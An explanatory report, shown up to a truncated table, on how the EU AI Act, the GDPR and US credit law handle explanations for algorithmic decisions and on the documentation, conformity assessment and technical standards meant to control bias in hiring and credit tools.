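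The organisation must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken", which the Act does not define. A cautious employer might take this to mean only the outcome and a statement that the applicant's score was too low. BEUC wants much more, including the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how the organisation used those data to reach the result. It also wants applicants to be able to tell whether the organisation has broken the Act, for instance by using a badly validated system, so that they can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems.

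The text of Article 86 partly supports BEUC. It refers to elements of the decision, so an explanation of the score alone would leave out whatever the recruiter added. BEUC also argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" should apply to the "clear and meaningful explanations" that Article 86 requires. A court could well accept this, since both rights exist to help people use other rights. But validation records are harder to see as an element of one applicant's rejection.

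A vendor may try to avoid Article 86 by arguing that its product is not high-risk. AlgoSoc warns about the exemptions in Article 6(3) for systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as those performing a narrow procedural or preparatory task. However, the Act denies these exemptions to any system that profiles people, as software that scores applicants on their personal traits usually does.

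Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A person refused by a fully automatic system would use the GDPR, so Article 86 matters mainly when a human decides with a system's help, or when the system uses no personal data. AlgoSoc gives the example of algorithms that select people for officials to investigate for fraud. Even there, the article's wording could make the right hard to claim. A family in the Dutch childcare scandal would have had to argue that officials reclaimed its benefit "on the basis of" a risk score that had only selected the file for checking.

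EU or national law may make exceptions to the right to an explanation, and Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request. BEUC wants guidelines that would require organisations to give prompt reasons when they refuse a request, and encourage them to explain significant decisions without being asked.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but applicants probably cannot make much use of it before 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the August date as when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that date, the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the timetable in Article 113. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

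Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes recruitment and credit scoring systems high-risk, is in the postponed part. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists these uses and has not been postponed. A deployer could reply, more convincingly, that no system on the list is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The amended text does not expressly settle the point.

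Many applicants may have to wait longer for an explanation because, under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. An employer that keeps using an unchanged screening tool from 2026 may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2028 or later. Organisations that provide or use systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

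Courts have already received questions about Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer invoked Article 86 to find out how the company had calculated them. A second Bulgarian case, which EU Law Radar summarises, concerns whether it is enough for an expert to have verified the system's result. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can yet succeed on Article 86. Apart from the problem of timing, phone billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III.

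### The American duty to explain a refusal of credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of a refusal. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot merely say that she failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score.

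The American duty is broader than the European right in that it covers refusals by people as well as by software, and applicants benefit even if they do not know about it. But it requires less detail. A lender must name the principal reasons for a refusal but does not have to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, for example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

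In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for the rule, told lenders that they must give reasons for denying credit even if they use a model too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty is in the statute and remains unless Congress repeals it. No federal law gives rejected job applicants a comparable general right to reasons.

### Where individual reasons fall short

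People use these rights individually, and a single letter rarely reveals a pattern. Suppose an employer truthfully tells 300 applicants that they scored too low on a timed puzzle. Even if women fail it at twice the rate of men, no applicant could discover this from her own letter. Enforcing the right can also take years, longer than most people would persist. OQ complained to the German authority in October 2018 and waited until December 2023 for the CJEU's ruling. CK was still in court in 2025 over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years after she had won her first case.

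Supporters can reply that one person's case may change the rules for everyone, as OQ's did for people with credit scores. Consumer groups can also bring claims themselves, as the consumer association VKI did in the Austrian case about payment options. And an employer that has to give reasons has to record them, so an auditor can count them. If the 300 letters all cite the puzzle, an auditor knows to check that test for a gap between men and women.

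A harder problem is that the organisation that owes the explanation may not have the information. An employer that receives only "do not recommend" from a vendor cannot say much about why. In SCHUFA, the CJEU dealt with this by holding the company that produced the score responsible. Article 86 puts the duty back on the deployer, which could bring the problem back. To address this, the Act requires providers to give deployers instructions for using their systems, but that duty, too, does not apply until December 2027. An employer buying a tool before then would be wise to have the contract require the vendor to supply reasons. The ECB's workshops suggest that some lenders would struggle to explain even systems they built themselves.

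A true reason can also be discriminatory. Sometimes disclosure makes this obvious. Dutch parents who learned that a risk model had counted their citizenship against them would have had clear grounds for complaint. Discrimination is harder to recognise when an employer tells a woman, perhaps accurately, that it rejected her for a two-year career break, because she may see this as just a fact about her CV. If she does suspect indirect discrimination, she at least knows which rule to challenge. But to show that the rule puts women at a disadvantage, she would need to know how many men and women it excluded, and neither the GDPR nor Article 86 entitles her to those figures.

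## The view that companies should document how they control bias: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies largely on records that an authority can inspect. It requires the organisations that build and use high-risk AI systems to look for bias and keep records of what they found and did. An authority could then ask an employer or its vendor for figures that a rejected applicant cannot get, provided that someone has recorded them.

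According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law is needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring tool or benefits system has treated someone unfairly. The Commission considers existing law insufficient.

One argument for regulating the process is that no single measure of bias suits every use. An employer fills one post from hundreds of applicants, so it makes sense to compare selection rates between groups. A benefits office has to pay everyone who is entitled, so the share of entitled people it wrongly refuses matters more. Exam-marking software selects nobody, so an auditor would want to know whether it marks some pupils less accurately than others. A single ratio written into law would be wrong for some of these uses, but legislators can still require every provider to choose a measure and show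 the results.

Preventing harm is also easier than repairing it. Real outcomes can be counted only after the system has rejected people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, leaving citizenship out of the risk model at the start would have taken almost no effort. It is less clear that a documentation file would have achieved this. Officials chose that input, so the file would have recorded their choice, and only a reader with the power to object could have stopped them.

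Finally, records made at the time are better evidence than an account written after a complaint. Suppose a vendor trains three versions of a model and sells the one with the widest gap in results between men and women. Without records, nobody outside the company would know that the other two existed. If the vendor has to keep dated test reports from the design stage onward, an authority can ask why it chose that version.

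### Which systems are high-risk

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the two ways in which Article 6 makes a system high-risk. One concerns products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, under the laws in Annex I. The other depends on what the system is for, and Annex III lists the uses. These are the ones that matter most for decisions about people:

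| Area in Annex III | Uses that are high-risk |
|---|---|
| Education (point 3) | Deciding admissions, marking work, judging what level of education someone should get, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment (point 4) | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance |
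| Public benefits (point 5(a)) | Judging whether someone is entitled to essential benefits or services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
| Credit (point 5(b)) | Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect financial fraud |
| Insurance (point 5(c)) | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance |

An insurer that uses AI to price car or home cover is therefore outside the list, however large the differences between groups.

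A system on the list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this in four situations. The first is when the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying job titles and dates from CVs into a database. The second is when it improves work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. The third is when it looks for patterns in past decisions, for example to flag a recruiter whose marks have drifted, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. The fourth is when it only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

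These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or performance at work. Without this rule, a vendor could claim an exemption by arguing that its scores only help to prepare for a decision that a recruiter makes.

A provider that considers its system exempt does not need permission, but it must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to an authority on request.

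An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose and so takes on a provider's duties under Article 25, even if it did not intend to. The chatbot's maker must normally help the employer by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Makers have a reason to put that in their terms, which would leave the employer documenting a system it knows little about.

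### What the provider has to show

Article 9 requires a vendor that sells a tool for scoring job applicants to manage risks for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. It must test the tool before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". If the vendor expects employers to interview only the highest scorers, it has good reason to test for gaps between groups at that cut-off as well as at its own default. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", initially by the vendor.

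Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test the tool. Paragraph 2(f) requires the vendor to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) requires it to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The vendor must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, under 2(d). A vendor using the pymetrics method would have to put in writing its assumption that people who have a job are good at it, and an authority could question that assumption. Checking for some biases requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which Article 4a lets providers use under strict conditions.

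Most of this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs the provider made. It must name the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, an option the Omnibus extended to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses.

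The tool must also be able to record events automatically (Article 12), so that someone can later trace how it behaved. The Act specifies minimum contents for these logs only for certain biometric systems. It does not expressly require a recruitment tool's logs to contain each applicant's score or show whether a recruiter overruled the tool. Whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so the logs may be gone if an applicant complains after seven months.

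Article 13 requires the vendor to give the employer instructions for use that state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could put fundamental rights at risk. The instructions must also give the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain its output "where applicable". A vendor could try to use those qualifiers to leave out an unfavourable result, but that would be hard to defend for a recruitment tool, since the Act treats recruitment as high-risk partly because of the danger of discrimination.

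Under Article 14, the vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it. The reviewer must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret a score, disregard it and stop the system. The vendor must also supply the tool in a way that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. These requirements apply to the tool's design, and design documents can't show whether recruiters actually overrule bad scores.

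Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become new training data. For example, if a tool recommends mostly men and then learns from the people employers hired, each round of training can reinforce the bias.

Two further duties are meant to keep this from being a one-off exercise. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping, with named responsibilities for managers and staff. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after sale and check that it still meets the requirements. This may be the most useful duty for controlling bias, because gaps can appear in live use, as they did at pymetrics. But a vendor usually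 sees only the tool's scores and recommendations, so it depends on the employer for data on who was interviewed or hired.

### What the employer or bank has to do

The deployer's duties under Article 26 are lighter. An employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the employer controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Before using the tool at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell anyone about whom the tool makes or helps to make a decision. Article 86 adds the right to an explanation afterwards.

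The employer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the tool. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Under the Act, these include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screening tool could count.

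Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to compare selection rates for men and women. The employer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so much depends on whether the vendor's instructions include such a comparison. This gap is odd because the employer often sets the cut-off and always controls how its recruiters use the scores, and the vendor cannot test either before sale.

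To reduce duplicate paperwork, the Act treats banks and other financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty and most of the quality management duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment covers: how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it will probably affect, what specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then reports the results to the authority. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

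The duty to do an assessment applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for the credit and insurance purposes in points 5(b) and (c). Most private employers are exempt. A city council that uses AI software to screen applicants for office jobs has to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software does not. A bank has to do one for credit scoring but not for recruitment.

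Private employers may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26 requires them to use the provider's information when they do. The Omnibus reduced the duplication for organisations that must do both assessments. According to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, they may include parts of the data protection assessment in the other assessment or refer to them, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI supervision, must produce a questionnaire template.

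*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so public authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it. It says the duties on providers, however, are fully harmonised, mainly to let AI products circulate freely in the single market. If the article is right, a member state could demand a stricter assessment from its tax office but could not easily add its own bias test for providers.

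### The evidence for a recruitment tool

The table lists these duties for a screening tool that a vendor sells to a private employer. Some of the evidence goes beyond what the Act requires, because a company would struggle to show compliance without it.

| Duty | Evidence to hold | Who holds it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Risks found, thresholds set before testing, reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Vendor | Authorities |
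| Data (Art. 10) | Origin and group make-up of the training examples, bias checks, corrections | Vendor | Authorities, including the data sets if needed |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Design choices, metrics for discriminatory impact, signed test reports | Vendor, for ten years | Authorities |
| Logs (Arts. 12, 19 and 26) | Scores, dates, model version, overrides | Whoever controls them, for at least six months | Authorities |
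| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Accuracy, known limits, results for specific groups when appropriate | Vendor and employer | Employer, authorities and, through the EU database, the public |
| Human oversight (Arts. 14 and 26) | Design of the review screen; reviewers' names, training and powers | Vendor for the design, employer for the people | Authorities |
| Accuracy (Art. 15) | Test results behind the declared figure | Vendor | Authorities; the employer sees the figure |
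| Quality management (Art. 17) | Written procedures and responsibilities | Vendor, for ten years | Authorities |
| Monitoring (Arts. 72 and 26) | Plan, live results, problems the employer reported, corrections | Vendor, with data from the employer | Authorities |
| Notice (Art. 26) | Copies of the notices and proof of when people received them | Employer | Workers, their representatives and applicants |

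Only the last row covers the applicant. She learns that the employer uses the tool and can read the public instructions, but she cannot read the test reports.

### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Providers of systems for recruitment, credit, insurance, benefits and education carry out this assessment themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body.

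Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps for a provider to assess its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned for at the outset do not count as substantial modifications.

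No regulator has to approve a recruitment tool before an employer uses it, but the national market surveillance authority may examine it later. If the authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documents needed to show that the tool complies with the Act, along with the logs it controls. Under Article 74, the authority can also obtain the training and test data, and the source code if it has exhausted other ways of checking compliance. For banks' own systems, this authority is normally the financial supervisor.

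Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can see the documentation too. Osborne Clarke's copy shows that, since the Omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. If the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law, Article 77 lets these bodies ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body that suspected a screening tool of marking down women could therefore get it tested without having to persuade the vendor.

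The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, with some exceptions, including certain systems from financial institutions. If a large AI developer sold its own CV-ranking product, the AI Office would investigate the developer, while the national authority would still oversee employers that bought it. The AI Office can order access to a system, appoint independent auditors and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate.

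According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of these duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies, so at the 3% tier a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. The €15 million tier does not cover Article 27, which generally leaves the penalty for skipping an impact assessment to national law. People affected can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the Act gives them no right to see the file that would support their complaint.

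### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no numerical limit on bias, and Articles 9 to 15 contain no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule. Article 9 requires thresholds, but the provider chooses them. One provider could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.9 in every job category, while another could set a minimum of 0.7 across all its clients combined. If an authority asked, each would have to defend its choice as "appropriate to the intended purpose".

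The Act does not specify a metric for bias. Annex IV requires providers to document the metrics they used to measure discriminatory impact, which could be selection rates, error rates or something else. The same tool can look fair on one metric and unfair on another, so a provider can choose the one that makes its tool look fairer. Harmonised standards, which give providers that follow them a presumption of compliance, may narrow that choice.

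The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish the results of a bias test. New York's Local Law 144 requires this every year, but for a much narrower set of tools. The EU database makes some information public. A provider's entry includes the instructions for use, so results for specific groups will be visible if the provider put them there. Public authorities that register their use of a system must add a summary of their impact assessment, but private employers don't have to register.

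The Act also doesn't require outside assessment for most of the uses listed in Annex III. Only biometric systems under point 1 may need it, and their providers can assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other uses, including recruitment and credit, without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

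Member states can fill some of these gaps for workers. Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, and allows collective agreements to do the same. A works council could therefore negotiate for yearly figures on promotions by sex, which the Act does not require.

### Whether paperwork can replace results

A vendor could satisfy much of the Act with good documentation even if its product is biased. The pymetrics case shows how this might happen. An outside inspection confirmed its safeguards during training, which is the kind of evidence a conformity file would contain, but the gaps still appeared.

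The Act's wording allows a vendor to run informal trials, see what its tool achieves, and only then write down a threshold that it knows the tool will pass. The file would look the same as an honest one. Compliance staff tend to be judged on whether a document exists, which is much easier to check than whether it is right.

Defenders of the Act can answer that much of what it requires is test results. Annex IV requires test reports and accuracy figures for particular groups, and a policy statement would satisfy neither requirement. An authority that obtains the data can rerun the tests and compare its figures with the vendor's, and a vendor that lied to the authority risks a fine. Had the Act applied to pymetrics, an authority could have asked for the results for each position, which is where the gaps were. If a vendor had found such gaps and done nothing, its own test results would have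 been evidence against it.

The Act's documentation requirements are good, but they rely on somebody reading the file. No authority has to read it before sale, and the people with most reason to complain cannot see it. The Act is weakest once the tool is in use, because no article expressly requires anyone to count who the tool selects. Article 72 could be read to require this of providers, since they must check that their systems still meet the rules on bias. Much will depend on whether authorities read it that way. The duties do not yet apply, so there is no enforcement record to judge by.

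### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The December 2027 date is generally the relevant one for employers, banks, insurers and benefits offices.

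In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union gave two main reasons for making compliance easier. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Both problems were real, but the delay also leaves people affected by these systems without the Act's protections for another 16 months. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan for monitoring systems after sale, which leaves providers three months to use it before the new deadline.

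The duties generally apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to launch before then and change little afterwards. How much they can change is uncertain. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment, and a system sold before the deadline will usually never have had that assessment. If a vendor trains a new model for each client, as pymetrics did, a model built in 2028 could also count as a new system.

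The Commission is also late. Article 6(5) gave it until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page presents the draft in three parts, on general principles, Annex I and Annex III, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

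The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding, and acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a vendor that classifies its product differently would be wise to record why. The draft covers only classification. Until the Commission publishes its planned guidelines on the Act's duties, providers have to work out for themselves what counts as a sufficient examination for bias.

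## What technical standards on bias and explainability require

The EU expects technical standards to define what counts as a sufficient examination for bias. A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out how to make, test or manage something, and companies do not normally have to follow it. A harmonised standard carries more legal weight. The European Commission requests it, a recognised European standards body writes it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal if the text is good enough.

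The AI standards are the responsibility of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021.

### How a standard makes a duty checkable

Since 1985, EU product law has stated the result that products must achieve, and standards have supplied the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

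A vendor with a duty to examine training data for possible biases could claim to have done so after an engineer glanced through the examples. A standard could require the vendor to name the groups it compared, count the examples from each, calculate a stated measure and keep the result. An inspector could then check each step, and a second inspector would probably reach the same verdict.

The Commission judges drafts against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, so a bias standard that only made vendors train their staff would not meet the checklist. When officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

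### What presumption of conformity gives a company

A provider that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the part of the law the standard covers. They can still investigate, but they need evidence that the system falls short. This helps the provider because it no longer has to persuade an authority that its own idea of a proper bias check was reasonable.

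According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. A vendor presumed to comply on record-keeping is therefore not presumed to comply on bias. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a court hearing a discrimination claim would still look at whom the tool rejected and why. These standards are written mainly for providers, so an employer that buys a compliant tool and then raises the cut-off cannot rely on the vendor's presumption to defend the result.

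Providers can use other standards or their own method instead of a harmonised standard, but then they have to show that their approach meets the Act.

### The European standards so far

Only one of the four standards most relevant to bias and explanation is finished. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
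| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 | Yes, on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft dated November 2026 | No |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |

**EN 18286** covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records the decision that cited the standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, which required a provider to decide and document how it would meet each requirement of the Act, and to set up procedures for data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.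 An annex to the draft, which was only informative, described how to consult people whom a system could affect.

An auditor working from EN 18286 would check that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. The auditor could pick one complaint about a screening tool and trace who received it, what they tested and what changed. If other evidence on bias is weak, the vendor could pass with a tool that recommends far fewer women than men, because the presumption of conformity the vendor earns concerns its management system.

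**prEN 18283** is the draft that should eventually define a proper bias check. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body, describes its contents as concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, both in data and in design choices. Davenport, who chairs the working group responsible, gives a more detailed outline from June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). It has sections on how bias shows itself, how to assess it in datasets, how to reduce it in raw data and in the labels people attach to data, and how to limit the effects of any that remains. Ten months after the Act came into force, the outline still had the note "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias", the part an auditor would need most.

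The draft also defines its subject oddly. The definition includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. Read literally, this could exclude a disparity that both the provider and the deployer accept. The description does add "in the context of the AI Act", and the Act covers discrimination that EU law prohibits, whatever the provider wants. The final text should make clear that such discrimination is included.

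As of June 2025, the group was not standardising the Act's permission to use sensitive data for finding bias. Davenport explained that this was a permission rather than a requirement, and that nobody knew how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

**prEN 18228**, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights. The EN 18286 draft borrowed a related definition of severity, which requires a provider to consider how many people a system affects and whether the harm can be undone. That matters for hiring tools, where a modest gap can affect many thousands of applicants. But prEN 18228 "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires each provider to set its own objective criteria. Like the Act, it would therefore let vendors use different minimum impact ratios.

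In February 2026 the draft standard **prEN 18229-1** still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The version in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sent out for comment that May, covers only logging. The logs are meant to let an authority or the provider reconstruct how a system was working, and verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. They are not meant to tell an applicant why she was turned down. She could still benefit indirectly, because if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may be longer than the Act's minimum of six months.

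The timetable is tight. CEN lists May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about a year to go from a draft for comment to the Official Journal. If the bias standard takes as long, it will be cited there in about November 2027, a few weeks before the high-risk duties apply. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards fail, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance instead.

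### Bias documents that auditors can use now

Three international documents on bias are already available. None gives a presumption of conformity, and they call for different work from an auditor. Suppose the auditor is checking the screening tool from the earlier example, which selected 50% of group A and 41% of group B.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC TR 24027, and the European bodies adopted it as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). It is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can fail an audit against it. It traces bias to human habits of thought, data and engineering choices, and describes ways to measure it, such as comparing selection rates or error rates. The auditor would use it as a checklist, looking for each source of bias in the tool, calculating the measures that suit hiring and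 explaining why she chose them.

ISO/IEC TS 12791 applies once someone has found a problem. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes it as a set of mitigation techniques for systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number. It therefore suits a tool that labels applicants "recommend" or "do not recommend" better than a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each candidate. The auditor would ask what the vendor did about the nine-point gap. The vendor might have given some training examples more weight, penalised gaps during training or adjusted the scores afterwards. She would then check that the vendor had measured the gap again on new data. She should also take legal advice on any score adjustment, since using different cut-offs for men and women is illegal for employment tests in the United States and could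 be direct discrimination in Europe.

IEEE 7003, a process standard from the engineers' association IEEE, calls for the developer to keep a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system could affect, which groups the data represent, what risks the developer found and what it decided. The auditor would compare the profile with the system's history. If the developer retrained the model in March but the profile has no entry after January, the developer has not kept up the process.

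An auditor could follow all three and still not know whether an impact ratio of 0.82 is acceptable. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, note that the technical documents the European bodies have adopted avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly, because experts disagree about both. The documents help make an audit thorough and repeatable, but the auditor still needs the law or a threshold from another source to reach a verdict.

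### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Vendors often cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside body certifies a company after checking that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and reviews its own performance. A certificate is evidence that the company has a working system for dealing with problems such as bias.

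The certificate does not show that any product is free of bias. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio and does not prescribe a bias measure, so a well-organised company can be certified and still sell a tool with a large gap in selection rates between groups. The certificate also covers only the activities within its stated scope, which may exclude the product being sold. An employer should ask to see the scope and the tool's selection rates by group for jobs like its own.

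The certificate also does not show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support the Act's quality management requirement and ruled it unsuitable, because the two differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act focuses on harm to other people. Buyers may still confuse the two, especially if the standard gains an "EN" prefix. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were consulting on adopting it as a European standard, which would add that prefix. ETUC's newsletter notes that there is no intention to harmonise it under the Act.

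### Documents on explanation

The logging draft does not cover transparency, so organisations that want guidance on explanations need another source. The newest international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254, which Portail Qualité's *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025), from Luxembourg, lists among the main standards for trustworthy AI. ISO/IEC TS 6254 matches what different people want from an explanation with methods that can provide it. For example, a developer may want to find a fault in the model, and an applicant may want to know what counted against her.

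The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more general approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs. The people who receive an explanation should be able to understand it. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. Under this last principle, a screening tool would return no score, rather than a low one, for an applicant whose test crashed halfway through.

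The most practical of the three is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. It sets out six types of explanation and advises organisations on which to prioritise in a given setting.

| Document | What to explain | To whom | Can anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
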